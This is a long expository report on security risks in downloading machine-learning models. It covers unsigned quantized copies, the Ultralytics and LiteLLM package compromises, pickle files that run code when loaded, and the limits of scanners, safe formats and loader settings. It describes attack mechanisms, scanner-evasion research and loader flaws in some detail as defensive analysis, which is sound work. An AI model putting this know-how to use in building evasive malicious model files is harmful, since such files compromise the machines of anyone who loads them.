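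Users may download a version of a signed model that the developer never signed. Many models are too large for an ordinary computer, so people download a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often about four instead of 16. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature does not apply to it because its bytes differ from the original's.

Whoever quantizes a model can sign the resulting copy. But Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that this signature would not show that the copy is faithful to the original. A dishonest person could add a backdoor while quantizing the model, and their signature would be just as valid.

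A better check would be to repeat the quantization from the signed original and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai tested whether this was possible for 198 of the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. The necessary weights and calibration data were available for 148 of them. None recorded the build environment, which includes the compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program) and its settings.

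These settings matter because they affect rounding, as they do in training. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. That small difference can change the scale the quantizer computes for a block of weights, which changes the stored bytes.

Unlike the randomness of training, this problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantized files from four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs. With the missing settings supplied, they matched seven exactly on x86 processors, the type in most PCs, and five on ARM processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested. It is not the default, though it raised the model's perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text, by only 0.06%. Until publishers record such details, the insurer's engineers could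 avoid the problem by verifying the original model and quantizing it themselves.

Repeating the quantization cannot expose malicious behaviour that was already in the original weights.

### What the records showed about Ultralytics

Ultralytics is a Python package for computer vision, the branch of AI that recognises objects in images. In December 2024 an attacker published four malicious versions of it on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software. Only two of the four versions had signed records, which makes PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) unusually informative about such records.

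Ultralytics used Trusted Publishing, a feature that lets PyPI accept releases from an automated workflow on a service such as GitHub. The workflow receives a new credential each time, which soon expires, so a thief has little time to use it. Without this feature, a maintainer uploads a release with an API token, a password-like code that stays valid until somebody revokes it.

Releases published this way can carry an attestation, a signed claim about how a file was produced. PyPI's attestations link a release to the workflow that published it, while the SLSA records described in the first section give more detail about the build.

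The first two malicious versions, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, came from the project's real workflow and had valid attestations. The attacker had tampered with the build cache, files that GitHub keeps to speed up later builds. The workflow used the tampered cache and published the result as usual. According to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024), version 8.3.41 appeared on the evening of 4 December and stayed online for about 12 hours. Version 8.3.42 followed the next day and lasted an hour.

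On 7 December the attacker published versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 using an old API token. Ultralytics probably no longer needed the token after adopting Trusted Publishing, but nobody had revoked it. These versions had no attestations and no matching activity in the project's source code.

Ultralytics' chief executive, Glenn Jocher, said the attack had "bypassed PyPI provenance signing". The security company Socket reports that William Woodruff of Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's attestations, rejected this account. Woodruff pointed out that the compromised packages had valid attestations and blamed poor security in the project's own build process.

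Woodruff was right about the mechanism, because the attestations on the first two versions correctly named the workflow that had published them. But users may have taken a valid attestation as a sign of safety and been falsely reassured.

The records made the attack much easier to investigate, though they did not stop it. For the first two versions, PyPI's staff could tell from the attestations and Sigstore's public log that the attacker had not used a stolen API token, so the malicious code must have entered through the source repository or during the build. Investigators later traced it to the cache. The other two versions had no attestations, which suggested that they had been released from outside the workflow.

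PyPI expects attestations to become more useful once installers remember how a project normally publishes and check each new release against that pattern. This check would have exposed the two versions from 7 December but accepted the earlier pair, because they came from the expected workflow. The right defence against the earlier pair would have been a stronger build system. SLSA's strictest build level requires the build platform to prevent one build from planting false files in a cache that another build uses.

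### Two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026

LiteLLM, the package from the first section that passes requests to language models, suffered two similar attacks in 2026. In March an attacker stole an upload token through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran in its build process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says initial evidence suggested that the attacker uploaded malicious versions directly to PyPI, outside the official workflow. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted more than 119,000 downloads before PyPI quarantined the versions, 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. The maintainers estimated the exposure at about 40 minutes, but PyPI operates the index, and its report gives the times of the upload, the first user report and the quarantine.

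After this attack, LiteLLM adopted Trusted Publishing, built a new release pipeline with more isolation between its parts, and began signing its container images.

These measures did not prevent the second attack. LiteLLM says its own release pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. Jensen and Wang (2026) explain how this happened in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. In May an employee had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool. Staff soon noticed and removed it from public view but never revoked it. In October an attacker used the key to obtain the GitHub login token of the organisation's owner, and then the tokens of two engineers.

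A release normally needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in the office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used the owner's access to make the pipeline fetch its code from a malicious repository, then started the release as one engineer and approved it as another. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the approval rule. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens instead to attract less attention.

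The malicious package was on PyPI for about an hour and three quarters. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access.

| Malicious release | How the attacker published it | Signed record | Would a check for the usual signer have blocked it? |
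|---|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 | Through the real workflow, with a tampered build cache | Valid attestations | No |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 | With an old API token | No attestations | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | With a stolen API token | Project had not yet adopted Trusted Publishing | Probably not, with no usual signer to compare |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | Through the real pipeline, with code from a malicious repository | Signed by the pipeline | No |

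A fuller build record might have helped in October, when checking only who signed would not have revealed the problem. If the record had named the repository that supplied the code, as SLSA records can, an installer could have compared that name with those in earlier releases and rejected the new release because its repository was unfamiliar.

LiteLLM replaced its image-signing key two days after the attack and switched to keyless signing in November, so intruders can no longer copy a stored key and sign with it later from their own machines. But an intruder who controls the pipeline, as this one did, could still make it request a genuine certificate and sign whatever it builds.

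PyPI recommends a precaution that does not depend on signatures. Developers can set their installer to ignore any release less than, say, three days old, which is longer than any of these attacks went unnoticed. PyPI estimated from the March downloads that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no such delay and fetched whatever version was newest. Waiting also holds back urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises developers to combine it with a tool that lets those through. The delay helps only if somebody examines the new release in the meantime.

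## Scanning pickle model files on Hugging Face

If a model has no signature, or one from somebody they don't know, the insurer's engineers can still inspect the file before opening it. Most inspection tools focus on pickle, Python's general format for storing objects, because opening a pickle file can run a program hidden in it. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories in March 2025, each with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle files in about 45% of them. Repositories that offered models only in pickle together had more than 400 million monthly downloads.

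Developers of leading open-weight language models now mostly publish their weights in safer formats, but others can reintroduce pickle files when they adapt a model. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that included an extra pickle file of training settings.

### How opening a file can run a program

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Python's loader carries out each instruction in order as it reads it. It keeps unfinished pieces on a stack, where it adds and removes items at the top. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives the example of a file that stores one sentence of text using five instructions: give the format version, give the length of the data, put the text on the stack, save a reference to it for later, and stop.

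Numbers, text and lists need only simple instructions like these. To rebuild a more complicated object, such as a table of weights, the loader needs a function from a Python library:

1. The loader imports the function that the file names and puts it on the stack.
2. It adds the function's arguments, such as the shape of the table and the location of the numbers.
3. It calls the function with those arguments and puts the result on the stack in their place.

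The loader follows the same steps for any function. If the file names a function that runs operating-system commands and gives it a command as the argument, the command runs with all the permissions of the person who opened the model. A pickle file cannot contain a new function, only the name of one that Python can already find on the machine, but this offers little protection because Python comes with functions that run any code they receive as text.

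Security researchers have publicised the danger since 2011. No simple patch can remove it, because pickle restores legitimate objects by calling functions too.

### Blocklists, allowlists and test runs

A static scanner reads the instructions in a file without running them. A pickle file must import a function before calling it, so the scanner can list the imports and look for dangerous ones.

PickleScan, an open-source program, compares a pickle file's imports with a blocklist of functions that attackers are known to use. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, also uses a blocklist, but it covers several other model formats and ranks each problem from low to critical. Protect AI's *ModelScan* page advises developers to scan a model before loading it, after training and before deployment, since someone could tamper with it between these steps.

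A blocklist detects only the functions on it. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argues that a complete blocklist would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. The company uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face to demonstrate the problem, and the scanners there did not flag it.

Fickling, a scanner from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist of imports. The company examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most of them used the same few imports. It put an import on the list only if that import could not run code, read or change parts of other objects, import anything further, or start another round of deserialization. Fickling can check a file against the list while Python loads it and stop at the first import that is not listed.

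In Trail of Bits' own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The company made the malicious files by inserting payloads into clean files, and the clean files came from the same hub as the files used to build the allowlist. Models from less common libraries could therefore cause more false alarms than the test results suggest.

A dynamic scanner opens the model in an isolated environment and records the resulting system calls, which are requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to start another program or connect to a network. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) presents one such scanner, which later studies call ModelTracer. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that ModelTracer found 14 malicious models among 12,793.

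Dynamic scanning can expose an attack whatever function the attacker used, but somebody still has to decide which behaviour counts as suspicious. ModelTracer raises an alert for four system calls, which start programs, open or connect network sockets, and change file permissions. It missed 40 of 84 malicious models in a test by Kellas and colleagues, largely because it did not treat reading and writing files as suspicious. Dynamic scanning also takes more computing power, and it can't reveal malicious code that stays inactive during the test.

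All three kinds of scanner look for code that runs when a model is opened. They do not examine the weights for backdoors.

### Which scanners Hugging Face runs

Hugging Face scans files with PickleScan, Guardian (a commercial scanner from Protect AI), a scanner from JFrog, the antivirus program ClamAV, and VirusTotal, which combines results from dozens of antivirus engines. Before joining the PickleScan project, Hugging Face had a similar internal tool. Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV with detection methods made for the hub.

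The number of scanners may make the protection seem stronger than it is. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports tests in which the standard version of ClamAV detected under 4% of malicious pickle files from Hugging Face, and VirusTotal under 8%. Both mainly recognise ordinary malware. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page, JFrog's scanner instead analyses how any code it finds in a file uses each function, to reduce false alarms.

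The hub scans every file each time somebody changes a repository, and the scan can take a few minutes. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page explains that when a file has no badge, its scan may still be waiting or may have failed, so a missing badge doesn't mean the file passed.

The hub also shows each pickle file's imports beside it and highlights any that look suspicious. Users have to decide for themselves whether to trust functions that are on neither its safe list nor its unsafe list. Kellas and colleagues describe a model for finding names in English text, with more than a million downloads, that carried a warning about suspicious imports. They had to review its instructions and then read the source code of flair, the library that produced it, to establish that it was harmless. Few of the insurer's engineers would have the time or expertise to do that for every model. Hugging Face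 warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

### The damaged files of January 2025

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious code but carried no warning. When someone loaded a model's pickle file, it connected to a fixed internet address and gave whoever controlled that address a command line on the victim's machine. ReversingLabs called the technique "nullifAI".

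PickleScan probably missed the two models partly because the uploader had compressed them as 7z files, which the scanner did not then support. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, normally saves a model as a ZIP archive with a pickle file inside. Its default loader could not open the 7z files either, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. The uploader also made no attempt to pass them off as a popular model. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new method than a live attack.

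The pickle files were also damaged shortly after the malicious instructions. PickleScan first checked that a file was valid and looked for dangerous functions only if it passed. Python's loader doesn't check validity first, so it ran the malicious instructions before reaching the damaged part and stopping with an error.

ReversingLabs confirmed this with harmless files of its own, which did nothing except write a short text file to the disk.

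| Test file | What PickleScan reported | What happened on loading |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | A dangerous function | The loader wrote the text file and finished normally |
| Damaged | An error, with no mention of the dangerous function | The loader wrote the text file, then stopped with an error |

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to identify threats in damaged files. Version 0.0.20 of PickleScan added support for 7z, according to the change log in Safety CLI's *Picklescan*.

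Scanners and loaders can still disagree about other files, so it matters what an organisation does when a scan fails. According to PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, PickleScan exits with code 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. If the insurer's download script blocked only files with code 1, it would let through any file whose scan failed. A safer script would admit only files with code 0.

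### 91 malicious models among 705,991

*Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the largest searches for malicious models. The researchers ran their scanner, MALHUG, for more than three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They collected information on 760,999 models but could scan only 705,991, because access to the others was restricted.

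MALHUG starts like other static scanners, by looking for risky instructions and functions. It then turns the suspicious parts of a file back into readable Python code and traces how data moves through that code. For example, if one function collects details of the computer and another sends them over the network, the combination suggests theft, even though each function has legitimate uses. MALHUG also searches for known patterns, such as malicious commands, that this tracing would miss.

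The scan found 91 malicious models, or about one in 7,800. Of these, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras, a machine-learning library. Some gave an attacker remote control of the machine or stole information. Others were harmless demonstrations by security researchers, so fewer than 91 were real attacks.

Even a fairly accurate scanner would produce mostly false alarms at this rate. Suppose it detects 90% of malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would correctly flag about 82 of the 91 malicious models and wrongly flag 7,059 of the 705,900 harmless ones. Only about 1.1% of the 7,141 alerts would be real. If a reviewer spent ten minutes on each alert, checking them all would take nearly 1,200 hours.

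| Harmless models wrongly flagged | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7,059 | 82 | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 706 | 82 | 10% |
| 0.01% | 71 | 82 | 54% |

Better detection would barely raise the share of alerts that are correct. If a scanner caught all 91 models but still wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only 1.3% of its alerts would be correct.

The total includes 133,058 empty repositories and many models in formats other than pickle. If we count only the 76 malicious models and the roughly 363,000 models in pickle and related formats, under 2% of alerts are still real. MALHUG may also have missed some malicious models, and Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many. If the true number of malicious models were ten times higher, about 10% of alerts would be real.

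An alert can still be useful to the insurer. In this example, it raises the chance that a model is malicious from about 0.013% to 1.1%, nearly 90 times as high. The engineers need only a few models, so they can easily reject a flagged one and choose another. Hugging Face, however, would wrongly accuse thousands of developers if it removed every flagged model.

Many of the false alarms come from getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Hugging Face labels it unsafe because an attacker could use it to reach something dangerous. Zhao and colleagues counted 3,775 uses of it in pickle models and found none malicious. All the other risky functions they listed for pickle appeared 78 times in total. Ohayon and colleagues explain that Transformers, Hugging Face's own library, automatically saves training settings in a pickle file that uses getattr. The insurer's engineers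 could therefore trigger the warning with their own fine-tuned model.

### A policy for each library

Kellas and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms by giving each library its own allowlist. Their program, PickleBall, analyses the source code of the library that made a model to work out which types of object the model could contain. It then lists the functions needed to restore those objects and blocks all others while the file loads. For a flair model, for example, PickleBall would allow the functions that the hub's scanner had flagged as suspicious, because flair needs them.

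PickleBall keeps separate lists of what a file may import and what it may call. The policy for flair allows 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. If a file contains an import or call that is not listed, PickleBall substitutes a placeholder, which causes an error only if the program later uses it. This lets some models load even though they contain leftover training information that the policy does not cover. Creating a policy took 14 seconds for a typical library, and enforcing it made loading about 2% slower.

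The PickleBall paper compares its tool with three others on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Earlier scanners had found 82 of the malicious models on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to get past existing scanners. One of the three other tools was PyTorch's built-in restricted loader, which has a single allowlist for all models.

| Tool | Method | Malicious models missed | Harmless models flagged or blocked |
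|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Static blocklist | 9 of 84 (10.7%) | 16 of 252 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer | Dynamic, with a list of suspicious system calls | 40 of 84 (47.6%) | 0 of 252 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One allowlist | 0 of 84 | 95 of 252 (37.7%) |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 0 of 84 | 51 of 252 (20.2%) |

Most of PickleBall's failures seem fixable. Of the 51 harmless models it blocked, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, Ultralytics' image-recognition software. These models use inconsistent names for the same functions, so the names in the file did not always match those in the policy.

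PickleBall also has limits that the test did not measure. An attacker might do harm by combining permitted functions, although the researchers knew of no such attack. Ohayon and colleagues add that PickleBall relies on the library's source code being trustworthy. If an attacker had compromised the library, as happened to Ultralytics in December 2024, the policy could permit the attacker's functions.

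A quarter of the models in this test were malicious, which makes the tools look more precise than they would be on a hub. In the test, 82% of ModelScan's alerts were correct. With the same error rates on the models that Zhao and colleagues scanned, it would produce about 44,900 alerts, of which only one in 550 would be correct. ModelTracer raised no false alarms, but the test included only 252 harmless models. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2%, which would mean more than 8,000 false alarms on the hub.

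### A classifier trained on instruction counts

Ohayon and colleagues built SafePickle, which calculates what share of a file's instructions belongs to each type instead of relying on a list of functions. A trained classifier then uses those shares to predict whether the file is malicious. The researchers collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face and labelled them by hand. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It detected 87.5% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless ones.

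Those percentages are consistent with a test on 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, with the rest used for training. With only 16 malicious files tested and two missed, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%.

SafePickle did much worse on files from another source. On the PickleBall collection, it detected 93% of malicious files but wrongly flagged 39% of harmless ones, while PickleScan detected 97% and wrongly flagged 7%. Training SafePickle on files from that collection instead reduced its false alarm rate to about 4%. The original version had probably learned what was normal in its training files and then flagged files that used unfamiliar libraries. The insurer would have to retrain SafePickle on the kinds of model the company uses.

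The paper nevertheless ranks SafePickle above PickleBall on this collection, with F1 scores of 81% and 76% respectively. F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one score. But the formula that produces PickleBall's 76% gives SafePickle only about 59% when applied to its detection and false-alarm rates in the same table.

SafePickle detected all nine files that the researchers had rebuilt from a study of scanner evasion, and none of the established scanners did. The researchers have not yet tested it against files designed specifically to fool it.

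Published error rates can depend heavily on the test, even for established scanners. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 6.3% of harmless models, while Ohayon and colleagues reported that it flagged every harmless file in almost the same collection. Ohayon's team counted any issue ModelScan reported as an alert, which may explain part of the difference.

Different studies also reuse many of the same malicious files. *DITTO* (2026) describes a scanner that considers the context of each function to reduce false alarms. Its test set contains 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones, which come from the PickleBall collection and earlier studies. Existing scanners found many of these malicious files, so the tests probably contain too few attacks that scanners miss.

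### New functions and harmless models

Attackers can download the open-source scanners and test files against them until one passes. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (August 2025) reported an evasion rate of 89% against the best of the four scanners they tested. Pradhan and colleagues (July 2026) reported a rate of 63% across ten scanners. The researchers designed their files to evade detection, so these rates do not show what share of ordinary malicious uploads gets through.

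Developers respond to such findings. Liu and colleagues reported their results to the companies and projects concerned, and by 2026 most of the scanners that Pradhan and colleagues tried could detect an example from the earlier study. PickleScan's developers published 20 versions between February 2025 and March 2026, according to piwheels' *picklescan* page. But a blocklist protects users from a newly discovered function only after somebody adds that function to the list.

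Some malicious files still get past the hub's scanners. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) lists at least 13 malicious models in pickle or a related format that Hugging Face had not flagged when the researchers scanned them. Five were still online in September 2026. Judging by their names, most were scanner tests rather than real attacks, but a criminal could have uploaded similar files.

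An allowlist blocks new dangerous functions from the start, but it also blocks harmless functions that nobody has approved yet. Liu and colleagues consider a single allowlist for all models impractical, because each library needs different functions and keeps adding more. The 16 libraries in the PickleBall test were harder than average to cover with an allowlist, since the researchers chose ones with their own types of model. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle, the problem was less common, but 15% still had at least one model that PyTorch's restricted loader would refuse. Users may turn off the protection to get their work done, and the developers of flair disabled the restricted loader for everyone who uses their library.

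The insurer can use an allowlist more easily than Hugging Face can, because its engineers work with only a few models. If Fickling blocks a model, they can check whether the library needs the blocked function and, if it does, approve it. They should approve it only for that model, because a general exception would also let later files use the function. Trail of Bits recommends avoiding the problem by choosing models in a safer format, such as safetensors.

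## File formats and loaders meant to make loading safe

Safer formats and loaders limit what a file can do when a program opens it. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared the file formats of five machine-learning libraries, then searched for flaws in two loaders advertised as restoring complete models securely. They found six previously unknown flaws, each of which could let a model file run any code its creator chose.

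### Code or data, whole model or weights

A trained model consists of weights and an architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses them. Digregorio and colleagues call a format self-contained if it holds enough to restore both. Other formats hold only the weights, so the user has to get the architecture elsewhere, usually from a library such as Transformers.

The researchers also distinguish code-based formats from data-based ones. A code-based format, such as pickle, stores a model as instructions that the loader runs. A data-based format stores a description of the model, often in JSON, a plain-text format for structured information.

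| Format or setting | Code or data | Contents | How loading could run unwanted code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, unrestricted loading | Code (pickle) | Whole model | The file can call any function |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading | Code (pickle), with a restricted loader | Weights | Through a gap in the restrictions, or through architecture code from elsewhere |
| Keras archive, safe mode on | Data (JSON) | Whole model | The loader builds something that its checks should have refused |
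| Keras archive, safe mode off | Data, sometimes with Python code inside | Whole model | The file can bring its own code |
| ONNX, a format for moving models between libraries | Data | Whole model | Through an extension library that the model needs |
| Safetensors | Data | Weights | Through architecture code from elsewhere |

Digregorio and colleagues left safetensors for later research, but it clearly fits their definitions of a data-based format that holds only weights.

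A data-based format is not always safe. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, can save a model as a graph of operations, with no Python code in the file. But TensorFlow's developers describe loading an untrusted model as insecure, and researchers have used ordinary TensorFlow operations to access files and the network. The risk depends on how much a file can make the loader do, whether the file contains code or only a description of operations.

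ONNX also stores a graph of operations, but it limits them to a predefined set. The documentation of scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning, calls ONNX the most secure way to save a model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) instead lists it among the formats that can carry injected code. Extensions may explain part of the disagreement. A model that uses only the standard operations gives an attacker little to exploit, but some models need extra operations from an external library, which is ordinary code.

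### What a safetensors file contains

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer replacement for pickle. A program loads a safetensors file in three steps:

1. It reads the first eight bytes, which give the length of the header.
2. It reads the header, a JSON text that lists the name, number type, shape and position of each table of weights.
3. It copies the bytes at each position into memory as numbers.

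Suppose the header lists a table of weights with two rows and three columns, and each weight takes two bytes. The table must then occupy exactly 12 bytes. If the header listed its size as 13 bytes, the loader would reject the file.

The loader never imports or calls a function named in the file. An attacker can put any numbers in the tables and any names in the header, but the format has no instruction for running them. A Keras archive also contains JSON, but that JSON names software components that the loader must find and assemble, which gives an attacker far more to exploit.

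The safetensors loader could have a bug, for example in how it handles a malformed header, but it does so little that there are fewer places for a dangerous mistake. The format also doesn't limit what the weights make the model do, so a safetensors file can still contain a backdoor.

In return, developers give up the convenience of saving the architecture or custom Python objects in the same file. Casey and colleagues also found complaints on developer forums about loading errors and about models that performed worse after conversion.

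### PyTorch's weights-only loading

PyTorch can open its existing pickle files with a restricted loader. With the weights_only setting on, the loader accepts tables of numbers and simple types such as text, and refuses to import anything else. In the PickleBall test, this loader stopped every malicious model but also many harmless ones.

For years, users had to turn on PyTorch's `weights_only` setting, which restricts what `torch.load` can unpickle. PyTorch made it the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025, so anyone who wants unrestricted loading must now turn it off.

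A flaw disclosed in April 2025, CVE-2025-32434, let a crafted file run code even with PyTorch's `weights_only` setting on. (CVE numbers identify flaws in a public catalogue.) The US National Vulnerability Database rated its severity 9.8 out of 10. The flaw affected version 2.5.1 and earlier, so turning the setting on in those versions did not protect against it. Version 2.6, which turned the setting on by default, contains the fix, so engineers who had already upgraded were safe from this flaw.

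Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* attributes the problem to a route through the loader that the setting did not cover. PyTorch has to close every such route because pickle can call functions. Safetensors avoids this by leaving function calls out of the format, so it is the better choice when a developer offers both formats.

### Six flaws in Keras and Skops

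Keras tries to restore a whole model safely, which is harder. Developers can use their own Python expression as a layer of a model, called a Lambda layer. Saving the model then puts compiled Python code in the archive. Safe mode, introduced in Keras 2.13 and on by default, blocks that code from loading.

Digregorio and colleagues found three ways around safe mode and three flaws in Skops, a library that Hugging Face introduced in 2022 for sharing scikit-learn models. Skops lists any unfamiliar object types in a file and loads them only if the user approves.

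| Loader | CVE number | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | The loader accepted functions from outside Keras as layers | 3.9 |
| Keras | CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | A model could misuse Keras's own internal functions, including one that turned safe mode off | 3.11.3 or earlier |
| Keras | CVE-2025-9905 | The loader ignored safe mode, without a warning, for files in the older HDF5 format | 3.11.3 |
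| Skops | CVE-2025-54413 | The check covered an object's stated type but not which part of it the loader used | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54412 | The name that Skops checked could differ from the function it ran | 0.12.0 |
| Skops | CVE-2025-54886 | While preparing a model's documentation page, Skops could switch to a pickle-based loader without telling the user | 0.13.0 |

The second Keras flaw shows that an allowlist can fail when the functions it permits can themselves do harm. To fix the first flaw, Keras's developers allowed models to use only a short list of trusted modules, mostly parts of Keras itself. The researchers then used functions from those parts to do harm. Keras's developers responded by narrowing the permitted objects further and blocking several internal functions by name. PickleBall could in principle have the same weakness.

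When the researchers reported the HDF5 problem, Google's open-source security team closed the report as infeasible to fix. The team said it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary", meaning it would no longer rely on the setting to stop a malicious model from running code. It also doubted that a truly safe mode for loading whole models was possible in Python. It said it did not speak for the Keras developers, who disagreed and extended safe mode to HDF5 files in version 3.11.3.

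The fix was worthwhile because an attack through an HDF5 file needed no special skill, but Google's position is still the better basis for planning. Three separate bypasses in one study suggest that others remain, and the insurer's engineers could not know about them.

The researchers also tested whether the hub's scanners would catch what the loaders missed. With Hugging Face's permission, they uploaded a test file for each of the six flaws, several weeks after the flaws became public. The hub labelled three of the files unsafe and never finished scanning another. It labelled the remaining two "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their format, Skops, which Hugging Face had promoted as a secure way to share models. The hub also marked a harmless Keras model as unsafe only because it had a Lambda layer.

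### How a setting's name affects users

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 62 people who work with machine learning, without telling them that the study was about security. The analysis covers only the 53 who had experience loading or sharing models. They looked at four short scripts, rated how comfortable they would be running each one and explained any discomfort.

| Script | Average comfort, from 1 to 10 | People worried that the model could run code |
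|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Some of the extra comfort is justified, since safe mode does block the simplest attack. But only eight people mentioned still worrying about code execution with safe mode on. Four were cybersecurity specialists, and the other four were among the 44 people from other fields.

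The names of the settings may matter too, since "safe mode off" sounds like a warning and "weights only off" sounds like a technical preference. PyTorch's unrestricted loading runs code from a malicious file at least as readily as Keras does without safe mode, yet far fewer participants worried about it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers told participants that weights-only loading required supplying the architecture separately, which some may have seen as a risk of its own.

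Participants were recruited through social media and direct contact, so their answers may not represent the wider profession. But the difference between the two Keras scripts is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Code shipped beside the weights

Weights-only formats do not store the model's architecture, so the user has to get it from elsewhere. For a well-known design such as Llama, the model's configuration names an architecture that the Transformers library already includes. For a new design, the developer may put Python files that define it in the repository beside the weights.

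Hugging Face's libraries do not run those files by default. They stop with an error message that points the user to the code and includes the name of the setting that allows it to run, trust_remote_code. With the setting on, the code runs with all the user's permissions, whatever format the weights are in. The engineers might read and approve the code on Monday, but if they download the model again on Friday without specifying a revision, they could run code that nobody at the insurer has read.

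Several flaws that became widely known in mid-2026 let a repository run code even when the user had left the setting off.

| Library and affected versions | CVE number | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the optional kernels package | CVE-2026-4372 | A field in the configuration could make the library download and run code | 5.3.0, released 4 March 2026 |
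| Transformers 5.2.0, when loading LightGlue image-matching models | CVE-2026-5241 | The model's configuration could override the user's setting | No later version listed as affected |
| Diffusers before 0.38.0 | CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 | The library could load code that its earlier check had not seen | 0.38.0, released 30 April 2026 |

Pluto Security found the first flaw. The kernels package downloads small programs that speed up calculations on graphics processors. The Transformers library copied almost every field of a model's configuration into its internal settings, including one that specified which of these programs to use. An untrusted configuration file could therefore name an untrusted program, and the library would download and run it without a warning.

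Version 5.3.0 ignores the field and requires trust_remote_code for any such program from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would prefer the library to accept only approved configuration fields, because the current fix blocks only two fields by name and a developer could overlook another unsafe one.

The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads in the six months before the fix, but this figure greatly overstates the exposure because the kernels package had only about 1.7 million in the same period. Pluto Security argues that the risk was concentrated in valuable systems, since companies that run models on graphics processors are the most likely to install the package. That is plausible, but Pluto Security also claims that every such system has the package by default, which is hard to reconcile with the download figures.

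Hugging Face released the fix ten days after receiving the report. But the release notes mentioned a security vulnerability only in passing, with no severity rating, and the CVE record did not appear until 24 May, 81 days later. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads.

The LightGlue flaw, described in the public vulnerability database OSV as *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), was simpler. When Transformers loaded a second model nested inside the first, it read the value of trust_remote_code from the model's own configuration. An attacker could therefore grant the permission that the user had refused.

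Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) traced the library's flaws to checking for custom code when a model was downloaded rather than when the code was loaded, which was a separate, later step. In one case, the two steps worked out the name of the code file differently, so the check missed a file that the loader then ran.

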